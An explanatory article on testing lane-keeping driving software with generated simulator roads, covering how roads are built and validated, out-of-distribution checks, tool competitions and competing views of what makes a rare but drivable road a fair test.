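# Rare but valid road layouts as tests of driving systems

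## How test roads are generated, checked and scored

Road-layout testing evaluates driving software in simulation. A program called the *test generator* creates a road, a simulator builds it, and the driving software, called the *system under test*, has to drive a virtual car along it. The system under test can be all or part of a driving system. Software engineering researchers have studied lane-keeping components the most, which only steer the car to keep it in its lane.

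Road generators don't have to copy existing roads, so some of the roads they produce are connected, drivable and recognisable, yet unlike almost anything in the driving system's training data. If the car leaves its lane on such a road, the failure may indicate a flaw in the system, a gap in its training data or an unsuitable test road. How people interpret the failure depends a good deal on how the road was generated, which checks it passed and the purpose of the test.

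### From control points to a verdict

A test road starts as a handful of coordinates on a flat map, called control points. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) seeds its tool, DeepJanus, with roads built from ten control points. The first is always in the same place, and each of the others is at a random position 25 m from the one before. The program then runs a smooth curve through the points, because straight lines would leave a corner at each one. The usual choice is a cubic spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that meet without a kink. DeepJanus uses the Catmull-Rom variety, in which the curve passes through every control point, and its direction there is parallel to the line between the two neighbouring points. Moving one point therefore reshapes only the nearby road, so a generator can tighten one bend without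 changing the rest.

The program then takes closely spaced points along the curve and passes them to the simulator. BeamNG, a simulator with detailed vehicle physics, lays a two-lane asphalt road over them, with a yellow line down the middle, a white line along each edge and grass beyond. The ground is flat and the weather is clear. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues, 2026) still defines a test as an ordered list of (X, Y) points that the simulator joins into a road. The study drew on a collection of more than 32,000 such tests. None has a junction or a roundabout, because the contest they came from allowed only a single continuous road.

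The car must drive from one end of the road to the other without leaving the right-hand lane. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) ran test generators against two very different drivers. DAVE-2 is a neural network, trained on examples of correct driving, that computes a steering angle from images taken by a camera on the car. BeamNG.AI, the driver that comes with the simulator, is given the shape of the whole road in advance and uses it to plan a path. Disputes about training data concern drivers like DAVE-2, because a planner that works directly from the road's geometry has no comparable set of examples from which a test road could depart.

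The simplest verdict is pass or fail, but most tools compute a number first. Riccio and Tonella's is

score = min (w/2 − d)

where w is the width of the lane, d is the distance of the car's centre of mass from the middle of the lane, and the minimum runs over the whole drive. In a lane 4 m wide, a car that never strays more than 0.5 m from the middle scores 1.5. One that is 2.3 m away at its worst moment scores −0.3, and any negative score is a failure. A graded score is useful to a search program, which can keep the roads on which the car came closest to the edge and alter those further.

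Biagiola and colleagues instead measured how much of the car lay outside the lane. They set the tolerance at 0.85 for BeamNG.AI, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, and at 0.1 for DAVE-2, at 25 km/h. A car with a third of its body over the line fails under the stricter setting and passes under the looser one, so a count of failures means little without the tolerance. The centre-of-mass rule falls between the two settings, since the centre crosses the line when roughly half the car is out.

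Some generators start from road components or real street networks instead of control points. *ROADGEN* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) assembles road networks from eight types of component, including roundabouts, forks and a U-shaped road with a 180-degree turn. *RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator on about 58,000 samples of real street networks from 144 cities. The generator draws a rough skeleton of main roads, grows side streets from it and then adds lanes. A generator trained on city maps presumably stays closer to existing roads than one that scatters points at random, but the system under test may not have been trained on similar cities.

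Suppose, for example, that a generator places a hairpin with a radius of 30 m on an otherwise ordinary two-lane road. The half-circle is about 94 m long, so four or five control points spaced 25 m apart describe it. The system under test learned to steer on roads with no bend tighter than 90 m in radius. Curvature is the inverse of radius, so the hairpin turns three times as sharply as the tightest bend in the system's training, and the car runs wide and leaves its lane.

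### Four checks on a road

Writers use "valid" for roads that have passed quite different checks. The least demanding check is whether the road loads in a simulator. Many simulators read OpenDRIVE, a file format for road networks whose publisher supplies a schema specifying which elements a file must contain. Some loaders check more than the schema does. The documentation for maliput's *xodr_validate application*, which checks such files, shows it failing to load a road whose first piece ends 4 m from the origin while the next begins at (10, 10). When Yang and colleagues tried a sample of their roads in a simulator with Apollo, a full driving system, over 92% were usable.

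Checks of geometry and connections are meant to catch files that load but describe a broken road. In *Integrating LLMs with QC-OpenDRIVE*, Müller, de Graaff and Möhlmann (2026) had language models write small OpenDRIVE maps. One model, Qwen 3, produced a file that satisfied the schema, but its two roads did not meet where the link between them required. Müller and colleagues call such errors semantic, meaning that they break the format's own rules. Professionally made maps can contain them too. In *Topological Analysis of OpenDRIVE Models for Advanced Autonomous Vehicle Simulations*, Lógó, Horváth and colleagues (2026) examined a commercial map of a bypass in Karlsruhe, accurate to the centimetre, and found that its 886 lanes formed 467 disconnected parts.

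A road network can be fully connected and still have poorly aligned lanes. Li and colleagues scored connectivity and alignment separately and found that every point in ROADGEN's networks was reachable from every other, but the average error in the alignment of lane ends was 4.80 m. Their own generator reduced that error to 0.24 m, with 99.8% reachability.

A single road without junctions needs only a few geometry checks. The contest organisers required that a road not cross itself, not turn too sharply and fit on a fixed map, and the *SBFT 2024 CPS Tool Competition Report* (2024) lists the same rules. freneticlib, a Python library that adapts the organisers' code, requires a road to have fewer than 500 points, fit on a map 200 m on each side, be at least 20 m long and have no bend with a radius under 47 feet (about 14.3 m). It finds the tightest bend by fitting circles through sets of three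 points along the road and keeping the smallest radius. The hairpin passes because its radius is 30 m, about twice the minimum.

None of this establishes that the result makes sense as a road. Here, *semantic validation* means checking that people could recognise and drive the road, not just that it loads in the simulator. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, explain why systems that learn from data need an external check of this kind. Unlike a square-root function, which can reject a negative number, a neural network that classifies pictures of animals will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. They count an input as valid if human experts recognise it as part of the domain and can confidently label it. The equivalent test for a road is whether a driver can see where the lane goes and knows how to follow it.

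A *valid road* is one that passes a stated semantic validation, so whether a road is valid depends on the rules used. *CrossTraffic* (Tamaru and Ran, 2026) applied American rules for two-lane highways to the towns that come with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Town01, an urban grid with a sound layout, passed only 57% of 715 parameter checks. By default, the program checked it as a highway with traffic at 55 mph. Its lanes are 4 m wide, above the 12-foot maximum in the rules, and its corners are too tight for a highway. Likewise, the hairpin is valid if the test is whether a driver could recognise and follow it at a suitable speed, but it may be invalid under rules for fast roads.

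Validity also differs from *realism*, which is how closely an input resembles real ones. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered photograph of a dog, which can look extremely unrealistic but still be recognisable as an animal. Similarly, a road with five hairpin bends across a flat field is unrealistic because no highway department would build it, but it can still be valid because a driver could follow it slowly.

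The last check compares the road with those the system was trained on. The *training distribution* is the mix of road types and features that the training examples were drawn from, including how often each occurs. An input is *out-of-distribution* if it has features that are absent or very rare in that distribution. The hairpin is out-of-distribution by construction, since the tightest bend in training had three times its radius.

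Researchers often make this judgement with a second neural network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. After training on the same images as the system under test, it rebuilds familiar images well and strange ones badly, so a large error marks an input as unusual. SelfOracle, a tool of this type for driving systems, fits a statistical curve to the errors on the training images and uses it to set the error threshold from a false-alarm rate chosen by the tester. At a rate of 1%, it rejects about one ordinary image in a hundred. Because such a tool does not measure bend radius directly, it might miss the hairpin, whose asphalt, grass and lane markings all look familiar. A simple comparison of radii would catch it.

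*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, 2021) applied a check of this kind to three test generation techniques and found that all three produced a significant number of "invalid" inputs. This use of "invalid" doesn't distinguish between whether an input makes sense and whether the system has seen similar inputs. If we separate the two, the hairpin can be both a valid road and out-of-distribution, and most of the argument is about roads like that.

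### What the test is for

A road that serves one purpose well may be useless for another. Many researchers want to find faults. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues describe the goal of testing as uncovering rare situations in which the vehicle acts unsafely, and they call a test "effective" if the car leaves its lane. For this purpose, one failure on the hairpin is useful even if hairpins are rare, because an engineer can look for its cause.

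Two driving systems can be compared fairly only if they drive the same roads under the same conditions. In the 2023 contest, the winning generator, CRAG, made BeamNG.AI fail on about 16% of its roads and DAVE-2 on about 4%. This doesn't show that DAVE-2 is the better driver, because DAVE-2 drove at 25 km/h and BeamNG.AI at 70 km/h, with different tolerances and on different roads. Some contests score testing tools rather than drivers. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) used 32,580 road tests with known outcomes to rank programs that put tests in a useful order.

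Others want to estimate risk, meaning how often the system will fail on the road. This needs an *operational profile*, the probability of each kind of situation in actual use. If a quarter of the roads in a test set contain hairpins and the system fails on all of them, its failure rate on the set is at least 25%, but that rate is no use as a forecast for a district where one trip in ten thousand includes a hairpin. The alternative, driving and counting failures, is slow. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that automated cars would have to cover more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they are 20% safer than human drivers.

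The final step is to decide whether to release the system. Riccio and Tonella summarise ISO/PAS 21448, a standard on the safety of assisted and automated driving, as requiring developers to identify unsafe situations and either show that they are sufficiently implausible or adopt countermeasures. The natural reference for judging plausibility is the *operational design domain*, the conditions, including road types, in which a driving system is designed to work. If that domain covers only motorways, the hairpin lies outside it, and the developer has to show that the car will not operate there. If it includes mountain roads, a failure on the hairpin is directly relevant to the release decision.

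*Representativeness* is how well a set of tests reflects a particular population of situations, so the term is meaningful only when that population is specified. For example, a set of alpine roads represents Swiss passes well but Dutch motorways badly. The population could be all valid roads, the roads in the training data, the trips customers will take or everything inside the operational design domain.

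### Two senses of "fair"

When people call a test unfair, they usually mean unfair to the builder, because the system could not have been expected to cope, given what it learned from and what its maker promised. A test can also be fair to the people who will meet the car, if its result is informative about what might happen to them. The hairpin can be unfair to the builder and still fair to those people. An engineer may protest that nothing in the training roads prepared the system for a 30 m bend, but a cyclist coming the other way wants to know whether the car will hold its lane, whatever roads it was trained on. A thousandth gentle curve is fair to the builder, but the cyclist learns almost nothing from the result.

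Four views have emerged of what makes a generated road a fair test. Under the first, any valid road is fair, and a failure counts against the system even if the training data contained nothing similar. Under the second, a test should stay close to the training distribution, because a failure far from it reflects missing data more than faulty driving. Under the third, each road should be weighted by its probability in the operational profile, so that a failure matters in proportion to how often people will meet that situation. Under the fourth, fairness depends on the operational design domain, so a road with 30 m hairpins is a fair test only if the maker has declared that the system can handle them.

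## The case for testing on any valid road

On the first view, a driving system should be judged much as the law judges a licensed driver. A licence covers roads the driver has never seen, and a driver who leaves the lane on a hairpin isn't excused because all their lessons were on gentle bends. A generated road is therefore a fair test if a person could recognise it and drive it, however rare such roads were in the system's training.

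This argument relies on Riccio and Tonella's definition of validity, under which an input is valid if people can confidently label it. A confident label means there is a right answer. A program that reads a scrawl as a 9 is wrong if everyone else reads it as a 5, however odd the handwriting, but it hasn't clearly made a mistake if people can't tell which digit it is. A road has no label in quite this sense, but there is still a right answer, which is that the car should stay in its lane. Roads are in one respect easier to work with than pictures, because bending a road doesn't change what the car should do, as long as the bend remains drivable. A generator that deforms a picture of a 5 may turn it into a 9, and the tester then marks a correct reading as an error.

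The definition leaves out realism and frequency for good reason. Riccio and Tonella point out that the available data often fail to represent what a system will meet in use, and that testers generate artificial inputs to check whether it can handle situations beyond those data. If every test road had to resemble the training roads, the test would have the same gaps as the training data. Riccio and Tonella similarly criticize tools that only alter the pixels of existing images, because such tools can stay close to their starting images and miss other valid inputs.

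People who favor testing on any valid road don't accept a gap in the training data as an excuse for failing on an unfamiliar road, since the builder chose the data and the customer has to live with the result. Riccio and Tonella (2020) call unrepresentative training data a common fault in systems that learn, and they gave one of their own test systems this fault.

### Searching for the edge of failure

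There are endlessly many valid roads, so a tester needs a way to choose among them. DeepJanus looks for pairs of very similar roads where the car keeps its lane on one and leaves it on the other. Riccio and Tonella call a set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours.

The search starts from twelve roads on which the car keeps its lane. The program makes a pair by copying a road and moving one control point of the copy. It checks that the altered road fits on the map, doesn't cross itself and differs from the original, and tries again if any check fails. The system under test then drives both roads in the simulator, and the program grades the pair with two fitness functions.

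One of them measures how close the pair is to the frontier. It uses the score described earlier, the car's smallest margin from the edge of the lane:

f₂ = score₁ × score₂ if the product is positive, and −1 otherwise

The search minimizes f₂. Two narrow passes with margins of 0.2 m and 0.5 m give 0.10. Two bad failures at −1.5 m and −1.2 m score much worse, at 1.8. A pass at 0.2 m and a failure at −0.3 m have a negative product, so that pair gets −1, the lowest possible value.

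The other function rewards variety among the pairs and similarity within each pair:

f₁ = (distance to the nearest pair in the archive) − k × (distance between the pair's two roads)

A pair scores higher the farther it is from the archive of frontier pairs found so far. Distance is roughly the number of edits needed to turn one road's sequence of points and angles into another's. Riccio and Tonella set k, the weight on the similarity of a pair's two roads, to only 0.01 for driving, so being unlike earlier pairs counted for far more. Similarity matters more when a new frontier pair resembles one already in the archive, because the program then keeps whichever pair has the more similar roads. The program runs for 100 generations and sometimes replaces weak pairs with new ones made from the starting roads.

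Testing similar roads in pairs guards against counting failures on roads that no car could follow. If the car fails on one road but has just passed a nearly identical one, the failed road is probably only a little harder than one the system can manage. For the 30 m hairpin, the paired road might be a 34 m bend on which the car stays in its lane.

The frontier separates the roads a driving system can handle from those on which it fails. The system passes if it fails only on invalid roads. Each valid road on the failing side of the frontier is a deficiency.

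Riccio and Tonella tried this on two versions of DAVE-2 with the same design and number of training passes. They trained the weaker version on images from a single wavy road, the curve y = 10 sin(x/10) in metres, and the stronger one on a richer set that included 30 varied roads. They used the design guidelines of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials to decide which frontier roads were valid. These guidelines recommend a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 mph, the car's speed in the simulations.

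The search found 142 failing frontier roads for the stronger version, and 141 of them had a bend tighter than the guideline allows. The one valid road was within the limit by 0.371 feet, about 11 cm. For the weaker version, 56 of 229 failing roads were valid. Riccio and Tonella also showed ordinary people one frontier road from each version and asked which was easier to drive. In 79 of 100 comparisons, both respondents chose the weaker version's road, and in 9 both chose the stronger version's.

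The size of the frontier gave less support. The frontier's failing roads were on average further from a straight road for the stronger version (57.2 against 55.6 on the distance measure), but the p-value was 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The difference was clearer for the roads the car passed (56.0 against 52.9).

The wavy training road has a radius of 10 m, or about 33 feet, at each crest, so it would have been invalid under the study's own rule. The weaker car failed on valid roads whose tightest bends had an average radius of 49 feet, gentler than the ones it had practised on. It had seen sharp bends but very little variety, and a tester who compared only the tightest radii would have judged these roads familiar.

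Two features of the experiment weaken it as support for the first view. The 30 roads that improved the stronger version came from an automatic generator, as did the roads that DeepJanus started from, so the result may partly reflect a system doing well on roads like those it learned from. More seriously, the validity rule was a highway guideline, not human recognition. The tightest bends on the stronger version's invalid roads had an average radius of 37 feet. At 15 mph, a bend of that radius needs a sideways acceleration of about 0.40 g, against 0.32 g at the 47-foot limit. That is uncomfortable, but ordinary tyres can hold it on dry asphalt, and a human driver could slow down. Many of the 141 roads might count as valid if validity meant that a person could drive them, and the stronger version would then look much worse.

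### Many failures or many kinds of failure

A tester can get many failures from one road by changing it slightly. If a car runs wide on a hairpin, it will probably do so again, in the same place and for the same reason, after the tester shifts one of the road's control points by a few centimetres. Biagiola and colleagues consider such repeats unhelpful for assessing a driver, since they are likely to expose the same problem. People who accept any valid road therefore tend to score a set of tests by the variety of its failures.

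They usually use a feature map, a grid whose axes are properties of the road or of the drive. Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, had people choose the road properties. Four assessors described 40 virtual roads and settled on how smooth a road is, how winding it is and how many directions it covers. They then rated 400 more roads, and the researchers looked for measurements that correlated with the ratings. Maximum curvature, the number of significant turns and the number of directions covered each had a correlation with the matching rating of 0.60 to 0.66 in absolute value, so the axes correspond moderately well to differences that people see.

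DeepHyperion-CS, the tool built on these maps, places each new road in the cell that matches its features. Each cell keeps only the road that made the car fail or brought it closest to failing. The tool makes more roads by altering those on the map, more often choosing roads whose earlier variants filled new cells or improved on the roads in old ones. A finished map might show that the car struggles on sharp curves whether or not the road is winding, which helps an engineer more than a list of failing coordinates. Zohdinasab and colleagues also used the tool to expand training sets for a digit reader and a lane-keeping system. The expanded sets filled up to 200% more cells than the originals, so a training set can leave much of the map empty.

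The organisers of the 2023 road-generation contest scored each generator by how much of a map of failures it covered. They accepted any road that met their three geometric rules, and they described each failure by maximum curvature, directions covered, variation in steering and average position in the lane. Dividing each of these features into ten intervals gave a map of 10,000 cells. They measured the features only within 30 m of the place where the car left its lane, so a road earned nothing for bends that played no part in the failure. A generator's score for one run was the number of cells its failures covered, divided by the number that all the generators covered in all their runs against the same driver. The winner, CRAG, averaged 0.085 against one driver and 0.138 against the other, so a typical run missed most of the kinds of failure found in the contest.

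A year later, counting failures gave a very different result from counting kinds of failure. Biagiola and Klikovits (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, report that a generator called OptAngle made BeamNG.AI fail 167 times per run on average, compared with 49 for AmbieGenVAE and 41 for CRAG. But OptAngle's failures covered only 0.05 of the map, compared with 0.13 for AmbieGenVAE and 0.11 for CRAG. OptAngle also came last on a second measure, which grouped failures into clusters, and last overall.

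Since then the contests have moved from generating roads to choosing which ones to test. *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) asked entrants to pick out failing tests from a collection whose outcomes the organisers already knew. With the best tool, ITS4SDC, 80% of the chosen tests were failures, compared with 38% for random choice. The organisers saw no clear difference in diversity among the tools, but they measured diversity by the average curvature of the chosen roads, so a hundred copies of one sharp bend would score higher than a varied set. A sister contest, described in *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025), had only one entrant.

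The 2026 editions asked tools to put tests in an order that brings failures forward. The main score is the average percentage of faults detected:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failing tests' positions) / (n × m) + 1/(2n)

where n is the number of tests and m the number that fail. If two tests out of ten fail, running them first scores 0.90 and running them last scores 0.10. In Aryan and colleagues' ICST contest the leading tool, RoadFury, averaged 0.80 and random order 0.50. The only entrant in Aryan, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2026*, averaged 0.79 when it worked, but it produced an ordering for only 5,941 of 41,600 sets of tests. Neither edition scored variety. The formula treats every failing test as a separate fault, so fifty failures at the same kind of bend count fifty times, which is what the earlier contests had tried to prevent.

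The preference for varied roads also assumes that different roads make the car behave differently. Klikovits, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this assumption. They planned to apply 47 measures of diversity to random sets of 10 to 100 roads, drawn from about 97,000 that BeamNG.AI and DAVE-2 had driven, and check which measures rose and fell with the variety in the car's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and lane position. They also proposed conditions for a usable measure. For instance, adding a road to a set should never lower the set's diversity, a rule that measures based on averages can break. The paper is a registered report, a plan published before the analysis, so it has no results.

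Attempts to shrink large sets of tests provide some indirect evidence. In *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2026) divided roads into straights, left curves and right curves. They grouped similar curves by shape and by how the car had behaved on them, then kept enough roads to cover every group. On average, this removed 89% of the roads but kept 79% of those on which the car failed. Removing the same number at random would have kept about 11% of the failures, so covering the different kinds of curve was an efficient way to keep them. However, the grouping relied on data from earlier drives, and road shape alone might have worked less well. It is also unclear how many of the lost failures were repeats of ones that remained.

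Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues studied 6,122 tests, half of them failures, to find what failing roads have in common. The typical failing road has a long straight followed by a sharp curve, so the car gathers speed and then has to steer abruptly. These roads had only low to moderate internal variety, which suggests that testers should make roads differ from one another rather than pack every kind of bend into each. Their best classifier predicted failure from the road's shape alone with an F1 score of 0.889. (F1 combines the share of predicted failures that are real with the share of real failures that the classifier catches, and 1 is perfect.) Adding data from the drive raised the score to 0.936, but those data exist only after a car has driven the road.

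The driver in that study, BeamNG.AI, has no training roads, but it still left its lane on a recognisable type of valid road. This is probably the best evidence for the first view, because the failures can't be due to missing training examples.

### Extreme roads and unknown risks

DeepJanus and DeepHyperion-CS both avoid giving extra reward for extreme failures, which addresses the objection that a program rewarded for failures will drift towards the most contorted road the rules allow. DeepJanus gives its best score to a pair of roads where the car passes on one and fails on the other, and it scores a pair of extreme failures below a pair of narrow passes. DeepHyperion-CS caps its fitness score at −0.1, so a car that ends up three metres outside its lane counts no more than one that is 10 cm outside.

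Both devices limit the reward for how badly the car fails, but neither limits how strange the road can be. Nearly all the failing roads that DeepJanus found for its stronger system broke the design guideline, and in a feature map, a cell at the far end of the curvature axis counts as much as any other. Only the validity rule keeps extreme roads from affecting the verdict, so the objection holds wherever that rule is lax.

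A good rule also has to account for speed. At 25 km/h the 30 m hairpin requires a sideways acceleration of about 0.16 g, which any driver could manage. At 70 km/h it requires about 1.3 g, more than ordinary tyres can supply. For a system that only steers and can't slow down, "a person could drive it" has to mean at the speed the test imposes, so the hairpin is a fair test at 25 km/h but not at 70 km/h.

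The other objection, that a count of failures doesn't measure risk, is correct. BeamNG.AI drove with the same speed limit, tolerance and time budget in the 2023 and 2024 contests. It failed on about 0.2% of the roads from the Spirale generator in 2023 and 46% of those from the OptAngle generator in 2024, so these percentages mainly reflect how the generators choose roads. Estimating risk in real traffic still requires an operational profile, which describes how often the system will encounter different driving conditions.

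Conceding this barely weakens the first view, which is about what the system can do. A single valid road on which the car leaves its lane disproves the claim that the system can follow any road a person could. Finding such a road also helps people who estimate risk, since they can't look up the frequency of a failure that nobody has found. Once a tester knows that the car starts to run wide somewhere between a 34 m bend and a 30 m one, someone can count the bends that tight on a district map.

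## The case for staying close to the training data

People who want tests to stay close to the training data argue from how a network learns. Developers train it to steer by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples, instead of writing rules for it. The main reason to expect it to work elsewhere is that new situations will resemble those examples. On this view, if a car has trained on no bend tighter than 90 m in radius, testing it on a 30 m hairpin is like examining a student on a chapter the course left out. If the car leaves its lane, testers learn little about how well it learned from the examples it had.

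### Software that can't refuse an input

Dola, writing with Matthew Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa, builds on the observation that a network, unlike ordinary code, can't reject a bad input. Feeding nonsense to a conventional program shows a tester whether its error handling works, but a network usually has no error handling to test. It passes any image of the right size through the same layers and produces a steering angle, and it has no way to signal that the road is unfamiliar.

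The builder of a network can therefore hope only for a conditional guarantee:

Pr(N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε

where N(i) is the network's output for input i, S(i) is the correct output, V is the set of valid inputs and ε is the error rate the builder will tolerate. The formula promises nothing outside V. Dola takes V to be the data distribution that the training examples represent and calls everything else invalid, whether or not people would recognise it.

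According to Dola, tests outside V have three drawbacks. First, they take time to run and reveal little about the behaviour the builder intended. Second, developers have to check whether each failure matters, and they may stop using the tool if many of the failures are junk. Third, the tests inflate coverage scores. Neuron coverage, a common measure of thoroughness, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a set level on at least one test. In ordinary software, bad inputs reach only the code that checks for errors, but in a network they activate many of the same neurons as good inputs. In Dola's example, a hundred valid tests of a small digit reader activated 36 of its 52 neurons, for a coverage of 0.692. Adding a hundred invalid tests raised the number to 42 and the coverage to 0.808, so a tester who relied on the score would have thought the invalid tests made the testing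 more thorough.

### Measuring how familiar an input is

To find the invalid tests, Dola trains a variational autoencoder on the same images as the network under test. This kind of autoencoder compresses an image into a set of numbers, each described by a mean and a spread instead of a single value. The program draws a sample from these distributions, and the decoder turns the sample into a probability distribution for the value of each pixel. The reconstruction probability is the probability of the original image under these pixel distributions. It should be high for images like the training images and low for others.

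The check also needs a threshold, which Dola sets using a second dataset of same-sized images unrelated to the task. For handwritten digits, these are pictures of clothing. The program tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one that best separates digits from clothes by F1 score. The best threshold scored 0.99, with false positive and false negative rates both below 2%.

But separating digits from clothes is easy. A threshold that did the equivalent for driving, separating pictures of roads from pictures of shoes, could well put the hairpin and a gentle bend on the same side. In *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville criticise the general practice of using a different dataset to represent unfamiliar inputs. They argue that the differences that matter in practice are differences in meaning within a particular context.

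SelfOracle, the driving monitor that Stocco and Calzana (2019) describe in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, needs no second dataset, because the tester sets its threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, ε. It measures an autoencoder's errors on normal driving as the average squared difference between pixels and fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to them. The threshold is

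θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

where F is the curve's cumulative distribution, the probability of an error no larger than a given value. In one fitted example the shape parameter is 15 and the rate parameter 392, which gives an average error of about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% then puts the threshold at about 0.065. SelfOracle also averages the error over several frames, so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

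Allowing fewer false alarms means more missed failures. With DAVE-2 driving and a variational autoencoder as the monitor, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% cut the share of crashes and road departures that SelfOracle predicted from 76% to 55%. SelfOracle's threshold depends on how many false alarms the tester accepts, and Dola's depends on which unrelated images the tester picks, so neither is set by finding where the driving system stops being reliable.

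### How much the filter removes

Dola applied the autoencoder check to tests from three generators, for four networks that read handwritten digits and four that read digits in photographs. On average, 42% of the tests were invalid, but the figure varied widely between generators. Every test from DeepConcolic failed the check, while one of DeepXplore's settings, which blacks out small patches of the image, produced almost no invalid digits.

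The number of tests rejected also depended on which model was used for the check. For one of the digit readers, the autoencoder rejected fewer than 1% of the tests from a generator called DLFuzz. PixelCNN++, which estimates the probability of an image directly, rejected all of them when Dola repeated the check.

Validity checks also disagree about driving images. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained four checks on photographs from a human-driven car and gave them images that DLFuzz had altered. One check accepted all the images, two accepted 85% and 63%, and the fourth accepted none. (The checks' average agreement with human judges was between 49% and 77%.) A percentage of invalid tests therefore means little unless the tester names the check used.

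Filtering can still save a lot of work. Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, altered training images with operations such as colour changes, collected the ones that a network got wrong, and discarded any with a score beyond the 99th percentile of the training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, this cut failures from 24,646 to 10,983, a reduction of 55.44%. The other three reductions, which involved handwritten digits or a finer measure of coverage, were between 7.72% and 12.77%.

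Berend's counts also include tests that the network passed, and these fit the theory less well. When neuron coverage guided the search, filtering cut the number of passing tests by 62% on CIFAR-10 and by 79% on handwritten digits. The network apparently handled many of the images that the filter marked as out-of-distribution. If so, a high score is a poor explanation of a failure, because many images with high scores caused none.

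Berend then retrained the networks, adding 10,000 failures to the original training set and measuring accuracy on 2,000 others. Networks retrained on in-distribution failures were 10.05% more accurate than those retrained on failures chosen at random. When all the added failures were out-of-distribution, accuracy fell by 54.62% on average. This is fairly strong evidence that very strange images make bad training data, although the size of the effect must depend on how many of the 2,000 test images were themselves strange. It is weaker evidence that they make bad tests, because an image that is useless for training can still show that a system does something dangerous.

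*Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020), a larger study, covered 42 networks and 1.2 million test inputs. It found that retraining that took the data distribution into account did better by up to 21.5%. Berend and colleagues want to separate errors caused by a poor model from those caused by a lack of training data. An engineer would fix the first by changing the network and the second by collecting more examples, so the distinction is useful even to someone who counts both as failures.

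Dola's and Berend's experiments altered small pictures of digits, animals and vehicles, but never the shape of a road. Their findings on wasted effort apply only partly to roads, because a drivable hairpin has a right answer, while a digit covered by a grey rectangle may not.

### When the training data settle the answer

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) give a more principled version of the view in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They hold that a test, whatever its distance from the training examples, is fair only if the training data are sufficient to determine the right answer. Otherwise, a failure might come from "a data limitation that no model could overcome".

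Their definition applies to problems that break down into steps, as arithmetic does. They imagine a simple learner that knows in advance how the problem breaks down and memorises each step's output for every input seen in training. The training data are fair if this learner gets every case right. This is guaranteed if the training data include every input that each step could receive.

Their smallest example has eight sentences of the form "A implies B", where A is true or false and B is a truth value with an operator in front of it. The operator is either "not" or "same", which leaves the value unchanged. To be fair, the training sentences must show "implies" with all four pairs of truth values, and each operator with both true and false. Four sentences are enough:

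- true implies same(false)
- true implies not(false)
- false implies not(true)
- false implies same(true)

The other four sentences are then a fair test, even though the learner hasn't seen any of them. If no training sentence applied "not" to "true", a test that did would be unfair, however simple it looked, because the learner could only guess what "not" does there.

Fair tests can be hard even though they are tied to the training data. Geiger and colleagues built a much larger fair task about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 500,000 training examples. The memorising learner solved it perfectly. Four standard networks scored between 47% and 54%, including one that had reached 98% on the training examples. Two networks whose structure matched the way the sentences combine scored 80% and 90%. Because the training data were sufficient, Geiger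 and colleagues could attribute the standard networks' failures to their design rather than to missing data, which makes fair tests useful for diagnosing faults.

The idea applies fairly well to roads, up to a point. A winding road made of familiar bends in a new order is like the four test sentences, because only the combination is new. The comparison isn't exact, since a car's speed and position entering a bend depend on the previous one. The 30 m hairpin, however, is a new kind of bend, and whether the training data determine how to steer round it depends on what the learner is allowed to assume.

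At low speed, the angle δ of the front wheels on a steady bend is roughly given by

tan δ = L / R

where L is the distance between the axles and R is the radius of the bend. For a car with 2.7 m between its axles, the angle is about 1.7° on a 90 m bend and 5.1° on a 30 m one. A learner that assumes this geometry can work out the hairpin from gentler bends. Without that assumption, a learner could match every training example with a rule that never turns the wheels past 1.7°, and nothing in the data would contradict it. Geiger and colleagues' definition has the same dependence, because their memorising learner knows in advance how the problem breaks down. A builder who calls the hairpin unfair is therefore also claiming that a driving system needn't know any steering geometry, and a tester may well disagree.

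### Rare inputs inside the distribution

Tests that had to resemble the most common training examples would miss the unusual situations that testers care about most. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, Dola (2023) therefore separates rare inputs from invalid ones. Dola pictures the valid data as points on a rolled-up sheet in three-dimensional space. Points in the gaps between layers of the roll are invalid, while points on thinly populated parts of the sheet are valid but combine features in a way that seldom occurs. Dola cites a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a lorry's trailer against a bright sky. White trailers and bright skies are both ordinary, but a test set could contain many of each and never show them together.

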